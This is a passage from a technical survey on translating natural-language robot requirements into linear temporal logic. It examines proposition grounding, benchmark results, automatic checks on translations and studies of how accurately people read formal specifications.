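Suppose the warehouse buys enough chargers that a waiting robot always gets one, and the robot's software records two facts about charging. `docked` is true when the robot is parked at a charger, and `drawing_current` is true when electricity flows into its battery. The rule that a robot with a low battery must charge before it takes another job could then become either of these formulas:

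- G(low → (¬accept U docked))
- G(low → (¬accept U drawing_current))

Both formulas have the structure of reading C. Suppose the formal model allows for dirty contacts, so a robot can park at a charger and stay there without receiving electricity. `low` and `docked` are both true in every state from then on. The first formula therefore holds, and the proof passes even though the battery is running down. The second formula fails, and this behaviour is the counterexample.

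*Grounding* is the step that matches each phrase in a requirement to a proposition of the formal model. It matters because a model checker works only with the labels of states. In the notation of Schön and colleagues, a labelling function L turns a behaviour x₀, x₁, x₂, … into the sequence L(x₀), L(x₁), L(x₂), …, and the formula is true or false of that second sequence. A translator can pick the wrong proposition, as in the first formula above. An engineer can cause the same failure without a translator by defining a proposition called `charge` and attaching it to every state in which the robot is parked.

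### VLTL-Bench

Most test sets for translation barely test grounding, because they assume that someone has already matched the phrases to propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that does test it. Its three settings (search and rescue, traffic lights, and a warehouse) each have more than 7,000 sentences and their own actions and targets, which combine into propositions such as `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`.

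The sentences come from 43 templates, 36 of them based on the hard sentences from nl2spec. A program fills a template with random actions and targets and varies the wording, and GPT-4o removes sentences that make no sense. One warehouse sentence uses "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass. It requires the robot to do at least one of three things at every moment: deliver the bench to the loading dock, stay idle or search for the wine glass. The correct formula is:

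G(deliver(bench, loading_dock) ∨ idle ∨ search(wine_glass))

The benchmark includes the right answer for each step, so researchers can score the steps separately. It also includes two *traces* (short sequences of states) for each sentence, one that makes the correct formula true and one that makes it false. The table gives the best result for each step, in percent.

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
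|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translating correctly lifted sentences (NL2TL) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding: single propositions | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding: all propositions in a sentence | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| End to end (NL2TL) | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

NL2TL also scored 94.9% to 99.9% on lifted sentences from four older test sets, so the problem looked nearly solved in earlier evaluations. The other two systems, nl2spec and NL2LTL, scored 26% to 38% end to end.

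The language models made mistakes, but the low grounding scores may also reflect missing information, and the two causes are hard to separate. One of the two prompts included a file describing the setting. The warehouse file printed in the paper shows that items have names but does not list the names, so a language model could only guess that the system's word for a long chair is `bench`. The full list also contains `chair` and `sofa`, and many people would choose `sofa`.

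The end-to-end scores have a different problem, which is that they probably count any formula that gave the right answer on both traces, even if the formula is wrong. They are almost identical to the scores from the separate test on traces. It is also hard to see how 46.2% of the finished warehouse formulas could be correct when the best prompt found all the right propositions for only 13.0% of warehouse sentences. Suppose the robot is idle throughout the good trace and does none of the three things in the bad one. A formula with `search(cup)` in place of `search(wine_glass)` then gives the right answer on both. The true end-to-end accuracy in the warehouse is probably well below 46.2%.

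Using only one trace would be an even weaker check. NL2TL's warehouse formulas were true of the good trace in 71.4% of cases and false of the bad one in 74.8%, but only 46.2% passed both tests. A formula such as F p, where p is a name that never occurs, is false of every trace, so it trivially passes the test on the bad one.

### Several propositions in one formula

A formula is right only if all of its propositions are right. If a translator matches each one correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all k propositions right with probability pᵏ. If p is 90%, this probability is 81% for two propositions and 59% for five.

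The VLTL-Bench results fit this pattern for about two propositions per sentence. The measured share of complete sets was 68.6% in search and rescue, where 0.823² is 0.68, and 13.0% in the warehouse, where 0.344² is 0.12. Errors are not fully independent, though, because a translator that confuses `docked` with `drawing_current` in one formula will probably do it in the next. A repeated error can make a whole set of specifications wrong, but an engineer who finds it once can correct it everywhere.

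### Choosing from a list of valid names

The newest language model tested on VLTL-Bench was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results on the benchmark for current models. The closest update is *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, which gave the models the full list of valid names. GPT-4.1-mini scored 98.4% on matching warehouse actions but 51.6% on matching items and places. GPT-4o scored 82.4% and 70.3%. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong matches, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages. Still, the list does not seem to have been enough for these models to match names accurately.

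GinSign uses a small trained classifier that can only pick names from the list. It first chooses the action, then any targets of the types that action requires. The warehouse has 80 items, two places and five actions. Delivering allows 80 × 2 combinations, picking up and searching allow 80 each, and waiting and calling for help take no target, so there are 322 possible propositions. Instead of choosing among all 322 at once, the classifier picks one of five actions, then at most one of 80 items and one of two places.

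GinSign scored 94.2% on warehouse items and places, and between 93% and 98% end to end in the three settings. But it had seen the names in training, along with the odd phrases the benchmark uses for them. On warehouse names held back from training, its accuracy was still 94.2%, but its F1 score fell to 66.7%. A company that adds new products every week would depend on how well GinSign handles names it hasn't seen.

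Newer language models have done better on other test sets. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 a list of propositions and five examples. The two models averaged between 76.5% and 89.7% on four test sets. These results are weaker evidence about grounding than those from VLTL-Bench, because some of the sentences, such as "First go to AP1", already contain the name of the proposition.

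### NeuroNL2LTL

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read a requirement, the name of its field and a definition of each proposition. For a car, p might mean "lane departure detected" and q might mean "obstacle detection active".

The language model writes in an intermediate language in which each operator has a fixed English phrase, and a conventional program converts the result into LTL. In this language, Formula C is "always, if low, then not accept until charge". These phrases are closer to ordinary English than LTL's symbols are, and accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7% when the language model wrote LTL directly.

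Quansah and Bonnah describe the conversion as correct by construction, but the rules printed in the paper leave out brackets. Under those rules, (¬accept) U charge and ¬(accept U charge) both become "not accept until charge", although they mean different things. The software presumably keeps the brackets, since its repair step corrects unbalanced ones.

After ordinary training on examples, the system goes through a second stage that uses verification results as a reward. It writes several candidates for each requirement, and training makes the candidates with higher rewards more likely. The reward is:

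R = α · [the text parses] + β · [the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial] − γ · (cost of repairs)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is met and 0 otherwise, and α, β and γ are the weights. A formula is satisfiable if some behaviour makes it true, and non-trivial if some other behaviour makes it false. The reward doesn't depend on the requirement's meaning, so the `docked` and `drawing_current` formulas would earn the same reward.

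The second stage nevertheless raised accuracy from 18.2% to 27.8%. Part of the gain came from more formulas passing all the checks, about 86% compared with 73% before. But the share of passing formulas that were correct also rose, from about 25% to 32%, and it is not obvious why a reward that doesn't depend on meaning would cause this.

The full system produced formulas logically equivalent to the reference 27.8% of the time. The next table compares the system with others on the same test.

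| System | Correct, no examples | Correct, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2% | 15.4% |

NL2TL scored 6.8%. According to Quansah and Bonnah, the general-purpose language models failed mainly on grounding, using proposition names that did not match the definitions or inventing new ones. The paper does not count these errors, but it does give counts for 100 wrong NeuroNL2LTL formulas that had passed the automatic checks. In 41% an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, and in 28% the system had confused operators such as U and W. Another 17% had a wrong, missing or invented proposition, and 9% failed to connect the requirement's terms to the definitions. These last two groups are grounding errors and make up about a quarter of the total. The definitions help, since accuracy dropped to 19.3% without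 them.

### Why the baseline is so low

GPT-4o's 8.3% accuracy is much lower than on Ma and colleagues' aerospace requirements, where it translated 43.8% correctly without examples. Formatting explains a little of the difference, since only 67.4% of its answers in the lower-scoring test were well formed, but only about 12% of those well-formed answers were correct.

The test data probably explain more. They come from a collection of over 200,000 examples described in *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026). A program enumerated the formulas first, and each one then received an English description set in one of 13 fields, such as aerospace or home automation. Real requirements start with something a person wants, but a generated formula may be one nobody would ask for. Some also nest operators up to 22 levels deep. That makes the task hard in a way that ordinary requirements may not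 be.

Scoring adds to the difficulty, because an answer has to be equivalent to one reference formula even when the English allows other readings. An example from the slides for the data set shows how this can happen. The requirement is that if an exterior door opens after 10 p.m., the security lights must turn on immediately and stay on until the door is closed. Quansah and colleagues pair it with this formula:

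G((t > 22:00 ∧ door_open) → (lights_on U ¬door_open))

The strong until requires the door to close eventually, which the English does not clearly imply. The formula also represents the event "opens" with the state `door_open`, so it covers a door that someone opened at nine and left open. And if t is the time of day, the formula does not cover a door that opens at one in the morning. A translator that handled all three points better would get no credit for it.

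Results on another test set show how much the choice of references can affect scores. When Saha and colleagues removed sentences in which words such as "first" had two plausible readings, the score for plain prompting rose from 76.5% to 97.4%. Those sentences were much simpler than the ones in VERIFY, so the effect on VERIFY could be larger or smaller.

The low baseline therefore probably reflects both the task and the scoring. NeuroNL2LTL was trained on about 180,000 examples from the same collection, so it could have learned the references' conventions, yet it still got 72% wrong. Either the formulas are very hard to recover or the English often does not determine them. Having a few logicians translate a sample would help to tell which, but Quansah and Bonnah report no human score. The three general-purpose language models compared all date from 2024, so 8.3% is poor evidence of how well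 a current model would do with a clear requirement and a good list of propositions.

### Building and testing a vocabulary

Engineers can avoid many grounding errors by finalizing the list of propositions before anyone translates a requirement. Each proposition needs a name and a definition precise enough to settle disputes, such as "electricity is flowing into the battery" rather than "the robot is charging".

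Other problems to watch for include the mistakes Newcomb found in propositions written by language models. Some propositions combined several conditions, which makes them hard to reuse. Others came in opposite pairs, such as "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". If the formal model treats these as independent, both can be true at once. It is safer to define only the first and negate it with ¬ when needed. Newcomb suggests supplying the propositions in advance, which takes extra work, but did not test whether this improves accuracy.

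A language model can also draft the list of propositions. For a study of Virginia's driving laws, Saha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 352 propositions because no list existed. The definitions then need as much review as the formulas, since an error in one definition affects every formula that uses it.

Once the list exists, a program can reject any formula that contains an unknown name. NeuroSTAR does this and then prompts the language model again. The check takes little computation, and skipping it can be dangerous. If a tool treats an unknown name as false in every state, then G(battery_low → ¬accept) passes in a formal model that contains only `low`, whatever the robot does. But the check cannot catch the mistake with the charger, because `docked` is a valid name.

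To catch that one, engineers can compare the propositions with recorded states of the real robot. They compute each proposition from the recorded data and ask someone who knows the robot whether the answer is right. For the requirement's word "charge", the comparison might look like this:

| Recorded moment | `docked` | `drawing_current` | Is the robot charging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to the charger | false | false | no |
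| Parked, battery filling | true | true | yes |
| Parked, contacts dirty | true | false | no |

Only the last row shows that `docked` is the wrong choice. A week of normal operation might not include that case, so someone may have to create it deliberately, for instance by parking the robot at a charger with the power off.

Recorded data are also useful for propositions that depend on measurements. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most research on translation treats propositions as symbols and leaves out physical units and numerical thresholds. But someone has to decide whether `low` means 20% of the battery's capacity or a certain voltage. If it means a voltage, `low` may become true for a second whenever the robot lifts something heavy, and a formula that begins with "whenever the battery is low" would then apply in the middle of a job.

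## Checking a translation automatically

A program can test a translated formula in seconds, before anyone attempts a proof. It can compare the formula with the grammar of the logic, other formulas, or the English sentence. The warehouse manager's rule, "When the battery is low, the robot must charge before it takes another job", is a good test case because it has four plausible readings. In A, the robot charges eventually, and in B, it charges in the next state. In C, it takes no job until it charges, and it must eventually charge. D is the same as C, except that the robot may never charge.

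### Syntax, satisfiability and triviality

A parser catches missing brackets and operators with nothing after them, but recent language models rarely make such mistakes.

A satisfiability test catches formulas that no behaviour can meet. Suppose the manager writes that the robot must not charge until its battery is low, and must charge at some point. A translation that omits "until" could be G ¬charge ∧ F charge, which no behaviour satisfies. The test converts the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it, then checks whether the automaton accepts any sequence.

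The formula G(low → F low) is trivial because F counts the present state, so every behaviour satisfies it. The program detects this by finding that the formula's negation is unsatisfiable. A contradiction fails on every formal model, so someone will investigate. A trivial formula is more dangerous because it always passes. The test does not use the formal model, so it cannot detect a vacuous pass.

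Quansah and Bonnah measured how many of NeuroNL2LTL's wrong formulas these tests catch. Of the wrong formulas, 8.7% did not parse, 12.3% were unsatisfiable, 7.4% were trivial, and the other 71.6% passed every test. The true share that passed may be higher, because the pass rate and accuracy reported in the same paper imply about 81%. A typical error was writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Both formulas are satisfiable and non-trivial, as are all four readings of the manager's rule.

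### Conflicts between requirements

Andresel and colleagues' LTLGuard tests for conflicts by joining all the formulas with "and" and looking for a behaviour that satisfies the result. If it finds none, it shows the user a small set of formulas that conflict with each other, called an *unsatisfiable core*.

This test can miss an obvious conflict between rules that begin with "whenever". Suppose one rule requires the robot to charge eventually whenever its battery is low, and another forbids it from ever charging again whenever its battery is low. A robot whose battery never runs low satisfies both, so the program reports no conflict. If we add F low, which says that the battery runs low at some point, the program reports the conflict. The test found the conflict in Andresel and colleagues' example about requests because one of the rules was that some request will be made.

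After one of those rules was reworded, one version of LTLGuard translated each rule correctly but joined the formulas with "or". A behaviour then had to satisfy only one formula, so the conflict disappeared. It is safer to have a conventional program join the formulas.

### Checking against base safety rules

Two formulas can be compatible without one guaranteeing the other. The task "deliver the bench" is compatible with D, but a robot can deliver the bench and still accept jobs on a low battery. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) therefore requires every behaviour that satisfies the new formula φ to satisfy each base safety rule ψ as well, which means that φ ∧ ¬ψ must be unsatisfiable. If this stricter test fails, it returns a behaviour that satisfies φ but breaks ψ. One language model explains the violation,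 another rewrites the formula, and the test runs again.

Li and colleagues tried this on 50 driving instructions written by GPT, with one base rule and no actual vehicle. Forty-nine of the first drafts broke the rule. The system returned a final formula for 36 of the 50 instructions, and none of these broke the rule because the system returns only formulas that pass. An engineer could get the same guarantee without a language model by joining the base rule to the task with "and", and checking that the result is satisfiable.

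The rewriting can also remove part of the task. In the paper's worked example, the driver must go straight for 200 metres, and the first draft contains F straight_200m. The repairs change this part to F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m, which means the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. That is always true, so the formula no longer requires the car to go straight. A triviality test on the whole formula would not detect this, because other parts still constrain the car, so a program should test each part separately.

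The base rule in this example is also odd, because its second half requires that in every state the car has arrived at its destination. A car that never turns and never arrives can satisfy the final formula while breaking the base rule, so the formulas in the paper may not be exactly the ones the program checked.

### Agreement among several translations

Two formulas φ and ψ are *equivalent* if exactly the same behaviours satisfy both. A program can prove this by showing that φ ∧ ¬ψ and ¬φ ∧ ψ are both unsatisfiable. It can then group the answers of several translators by meaning, even when they are written differently, and treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

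Agreement between translators is stronger evidence that a translation is correct when they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two translators each choose correctly between U and W 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, no better than one translator alone. Language models share some mistakes. Most attempts at Newcomb's manual-override requirement were wrong, so a majority vote would probably have chosen a wrong formula.

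In NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues use disagreements between candidate translations to guide revisions. Two language models, each at two randomness settings, write four candidates. A program constructs behaviours that satisfy some candidates and break others, and a language model judges whether the English allows them. The translators then revise their formulas using these verdicts and each other's formulas. On six versions of older test sets, which include robot commands, the results ranged from 0.7 percentage points worse than plain prompting to 5.4 points better.

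Saha and colleagues also applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. The four first drafts were equivalent for only a quarter of the sections, but the translators eventually converged on a formula for 107. One of these formulas was trivial. For each of the other 106, a program produced a behaviour that breaks the formula, and human reviewers confirmed in 89 cases that it also breaks the law. In the remaining 17, the formula forbids something the reviewers were not sure the law forbids. The other 89 formulas may contain errors too, since the reviewers checked only one violation of each.

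### Translating back into English

Another test is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. This works well when the formula has lost a condition or reversed an implication. It works much less well for C and D, because both translate naturally as "when the battery is low, the robot takes no job until it charges". The back-translation can distinguish them only if it states whether the robot may wait forever.

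*VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison by measuring how similar the wording of the two texts is. Such a measure can ignore word order, in which case it scores "the robot charges before it takes a job" and "the robot takes a job before it charges" as identical. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 2,100 logic puzzles, which involved no agents and no operators for time. They accepted only translations with a similarity of at least 75%, which kept 68% of them. About 94% of those were correct, but 94.46% of all the translations were correct too, so the filter discarded about a third for no visible gain. A translation counted as correct if a solver, a program that decides logical questions, gave the right answer on whether the puzzle can be satisfied, which can happen even when the formula is wrong. Liu and colleagues state that their comparison does not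 test whether the formula and the sentence mean the same.

### FOL-Proof and language-model judges

A second language model can judge the formula directly, although such judges often disagreed with human experts in the study of alternating-time temporal logic. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares judges and back-translation with a checker that reaches its verdict without a language model. The checker uses a hand-written grammar of English to list the possible structures of a sentence, and fixed rules to turn each structure into a formula. For example, "every student read a book" gets one formula in which all the students read the same book and another in which their books may differ. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any formula on the list.

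FOL-Proof certifies the candidate if it finds a match. It rejects the candidate only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and found no match. If the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot handle the sentence, it abstains.

The next table shows results for 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a correct formula and half with a formula containing one deliberate error.

| Check | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
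|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best single judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Back-translation, then a new formula tested for equivalence | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The majority vote missed more errors than the best single judge because the judges all tended to accept translations. They were small language models from 2024, so current models may do much better.

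FOL-Proof's accuracy depends on how often it abstains. Clark and Katz used it to filter the input to a program that solves reasoning problems. Every answer the program gave was right, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three test sets, because a single uncertified sentence blocked the whole problem.

FOL-Proof also certifies readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. For example, it accepted "some A is not P" as meaning that no A is P. The sentences came from logic exercises rather than from requirements for agents, and the target logic has "every" and "some" but no operators for time. Someone could extend the rules to cover "until", but if the new rules allowed both the strong and the weak reading, FOL-Proof would certify both C and D.

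### Safe Autoformalization

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) allows a formula to be stricter or looser than the intended requirement, depending on its use. A formula is *sufficient* if everything that satisfies it also meets the requirement, and *necessary* if everything that meets the requirement also satisfies it. A specification that engineers want to prove should be sufficient. An assumption about someone else's component should be necessary, so that engineers assume no more than the component's own requirement guarantees.

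If the manager meant C, D is necessary but not sufficient, so a robot that never charges could still be proven to satisfy D. If the manager meant D, C is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be.

To find a sufficient formula, a language model writes a pool of candidates and a solver orders them by strength. The search starts with the strongest candidates and tries to move to weaker ones. Before each move from a formula u to a weaker formula v, the solver computes v ∧ ¬u, which describes the extra cases that v allows, and a language model decides whether those cases still meet the requirement. For the move from C to D, the extra cases are those in which the battery runs low and the robot never charges or takes a job again, so the language model only has to decide whether the robot may wait forever.

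If the language model wrongly says no, the search keeps a formula that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved that the search always returns sufficient formulas if the model never wrongly says yes. A second search finds the strongest necessary formulas, and the solver computes a formula for the gap between the two results, called the *ambiguity residue*. If anything can satisfy the residue, the requirement may still be ambiguous.

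They tested this on 64 rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services, not on agents. For 44 rules, all the candidates were equivalent. An expert judged the selections for the other 20.

| Method | Sufficient | Too weak | No formula selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering by strength | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 18 | 2 | 0 |
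| One question per candidate, without the ordering | 9 | 5 | 6 |

One of their examples shows how the most common translation can be wrong. A rule requires all methods in an application's interface to have logging enabled. The largest group, with four of the ten candidates, accepted an interface with no methods at all, because no method in it lacked logging. The intended formula, from a group of three, required at least one method. The residue was exactly the condition "there are no methods", which is easy to turn into a question for the user.

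The figures for the 20 rules do not measure how often the candidates for the other 44 all agreed but were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the candidates and answered the questions about them, so it could repeat the same misreading in its answers. In a larger test with 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found three selections that were too weak. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that the same language model had flagged. They concede that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence".

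### Three traces for the manager

The manager may never have thought about a warehouse with no free charger. If so, the sentence does not settle whether C or D is right, and no test of the formula can settle it either. A program can still find a case to ask the manager about by testing C and D for equivalence. It finds a behaviour that satisfies only D, in which the battery is low forever and the robot takes no job. The manager can judge that behaviour without reading any logic.

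Three traces are enough to distinguish all four readings. In the first and third, the robot stays idle after the last state shown. The table shows whether each trace satisfies each formula.

| Trace | A: G(low → F charge) | B: G(low → X charge) | C: G(low → (¬accept U charge)) | D: G(low → (¬accept W charge)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, accept, charge | yes | no | no | no |
| low forever | no | no | no | yes |
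| low, low, charge | yes | no | yes | yes |

For each trace, the program asks the manager whether the robot has followed the rule:

- The battery runs low, the robot takes another job, and then it charges.
- The battery runs low, and the robot waits forever without taking a job.
- The battery runs low, the robot waits for one more step, and then it charges.

The answers "no, no, yes" match only the column for C, and "no, yes, yes" match only D. If the answers match no column, all four formulas are wrong. For example, a manager who says yes three times may want to allow one last job before charging. The question has to be about the rule, because a manager who meant D may still dislike seeing a robot wait forever.

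*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the same idea, but starts from all formulas up to a certain size, sometimes millions, instead of a handful of translations. The program removes formulas that contradict the user's answers so far, picks two of those that remain, constructs a trace on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. In one example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program found the right formula after 20 labelled traces, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in English.

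Across 36 target formulas, 16 of them set in simulated environments, the program always found the right one. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more if any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more if the environment ruled some out. The traces use the same propositions as the formulas, so a user cannot learn from them that `charge` is true of a robot parked at a dead charger. The "user" was a program that knew the target formula and always labelled traces correctly. A person might mislabel a trace, and a single wrong label removes the intended formula from the list.

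## Whether people can check a formal specification

Most translation methods end with a person approving the formula. nl2spec needs a user who can correct an operator, ConformalNL2LTL leaves the final choice to the user, and Newcomb advises developers to take special care over any formula containing an "if … then". Researchers often assume that people can check formulas but rarely test whether they can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic specifications as interpretable. None of these papers had anyone other than their authors try to interpret one.

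### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, some of them recruited from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a set of rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with time limits, next to a grid with a blue agent, a flag and sometimes red agents that never move. Blue wins by fetching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding red. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid (every path that follows them wins), could not be satisfied by any path, or allowed blue to lose.

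An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose blue starts at home and has 30 steps:

F[0,20] at_flag ∧ F[0,30] at_home ∧ G[0,30] ¬near_red

Blue can satisfy these rules and still lose. They seem to require blue to fetch the flag, come home and keep away from red, but blue is already at home at step 0, so it satisfies the second rule before it moves. It can then walk to the flag and stay there. The fix is to put the trip home inside the first rule, as in F[0,20](at_flag ∧ F[0,10] at_home).

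Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

When the rules allowed blue to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one way for blue to win. Missing a possible loss is the more dangerous error, because a reviewer who makes it approves a specification that permits an accident.

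Participants saw the rules as a raw formula, as indented English with each condition on its own line, or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Expertise helped only a little. The correlation between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy was 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. With so few experts the result is tentative, but it suggests that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their answer is correct. The game was new to everyone, and formal methods experts rarely check rules by hand, so practice at this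 task might help more than general knowledge of logic.

### Drawing example paths

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning, in which people work through examples themselves, would help. In a similar game, 55 adults each judged ten sets of rules, with only "valid" and "invalid" as possible answers. A control group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw paths that followed the rules, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

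| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of five or even ten points, so the result counts against a large benefit but not a modest one. Overall accuracy was 65%. This is a smaller improvement on the first experiment than it seems, because guessing between two answers gives 50%, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who gave up.

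The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules, sometimes because people were off by one step and sometimes because they ignored part of the specification. But drawing correct paths did not guarantee a correct answer, since three winning paths show that the rules allow a win, not that they guarantee one. When the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that followed the rules.

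One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A model checker works in much the same way. In a real project, a program could have answered the questions in both experiments, because winning has a precise definition. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

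### Common misreadings of LTL

Reading a single formula is easier than judging a set of rules, but people still make many mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, and English sentences into LTL. A follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), tested other groups, including specialists at a symposium, who also answered questions about a variant of LTL for finite sequences.

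| Group | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students after four lectures | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 20% | 34% |

Every group made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them, which supports having a language model write the formula and a person review it. However, the reading scores may be too high, because someone who translates ¬accept U charge as "the robot accepts no job until it charges" could get credit without knowing whether the robot has to charge.

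Greenman and colleagues found the same misconceptions repeatedly. The formulas in the next table are about the warehouse robot, but each one illustrates a type of error they found.

| Formula | What people take it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| low → ¬accept | The robot never accepts a job on a low battery. | The rule applies only to the first state. |
| charge | The robot charges at some point. | The robot is charging in the first state. |
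| ¬accept U charge | The robot may wait forever without charging. | The robot must eventually charge. |
| warning_light U charge | The light goes out when charging starts. | The light may stay on. |
| G(low → charge) | A robot with a low battery charges in the next state. | It is charging in the same state. |
| F(charge ∧ X G ¬charge) | The robot charges exactly once. | There is a last time it charges, perhaps after many others. |

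The mistake about U in the third row was especially common. About half of the 57 students made it when translating formulas into English, as did nine of 11 students in later interviews and two of the researchers. Four researchers made the mistake in the last row when writing formulas, and some symposium attendees made it too.

People also added operators that did not belong. One common mistake was to write G(red) U ¬red, presumably to say that a light stays red until it goes off. This formula is true if the light is off in the first state, because "until" is then satisfied at once and G(red) never has to hold. Greenman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call it unsatisfiable, which shows that even specialists writing about misconceptions can get a five-symbol formula wrong.

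Some of these misreadings are more dangerous for a reviewer than others. A reviewer who reads U as W believes the formula is weaker than it is, so if the formula passes the check, the robot does everything the reviewer expects and also charges. The same mistake in an assumption about the robot's surroundings could hide a failure. A reviewer who mentally adds a missing G believes the formula is stronger than it is. In the four-state warehouse robot, low → ¬accept passes because the battery is not low in the first state, and the formula does not restrict the robot after that.

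Language models leave out operators too. Newcomb recorded 18 missing temporal operators in 450 generated formulas. When the missing operator is G, a reviewer may not notice because people tend to read the formula as if it were there. A program that flags every safety rule that does not begin with G would probably be more reliable than asking reviewers to look for the omission.

### A pattern language in restricted English

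Reviewers could read restricted English instead of formulas, as they can with FRET. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested HanforPL, a language in which every sentence pattern has a fixed meaning in logic. The 36 participants were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. For each of 17 patterns, each participant judged whether each of four timing diagrams satisfied the sentence. The diagrams showed when each fact was true.

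The 26 participants with no training in HanforPL answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the ten with some training answered 79% correctly, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy was highest for simple patterns: 99% for "it is always the case that R holds", 94% for "initially R holds" and 90% for "R holds at least every 2 seconds".

A few ordinary phrases caused most of the trouble:

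- "If R holds, then S holds as well" allows S to be true without R, but 36% of participants saw this as a violation in one diagram. Of the six with little or no training in logic, five made the mistake.
- "If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" allows R and S to begin together. Only 47% accepted this, perhaps because people expect an effect to come after its cause.
- "Once R becomes satisfied" refers to a change from false to true. When R was true from the start of the diagram, only 11% to 17% gave the correct answer. Most participants seem to have assumed that R had just become true.

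Henkel and colleagues consider the language understandable even without training, because they deliberately chose difficult cases and real requirements mostly use the simpler patterns. Their argument is convincing for "always" but less so for the one-second rule, which they also count among the common patterns, because it sets aside the diagram in which R and S begin together. The same problem could arise with the warehouse robot. If a rule requires a robot with a low battery to charge within a minute, a reviewer might wrongly think it forbids the robot from already being at the charger.

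Experience in formal logic strongly predicted accuracy here, with a correlation of 0.65. Experience in requirements engineering was not a significant predictor, so the people who usually write requirements may not be the best at checking their formal versions.

### Why the scores differ

The experiments used different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Henkel and colleagues' participants compared one sentence with one behaviour, which they could follow from left to right on the diagram. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to understand each of several rules, combine them, and search for an exception among all the paths the rules allowed together, including paths that nobody had drawn.

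Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study of Z, another specification language, that found a similar drop. Students in a course on specification recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but scored 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

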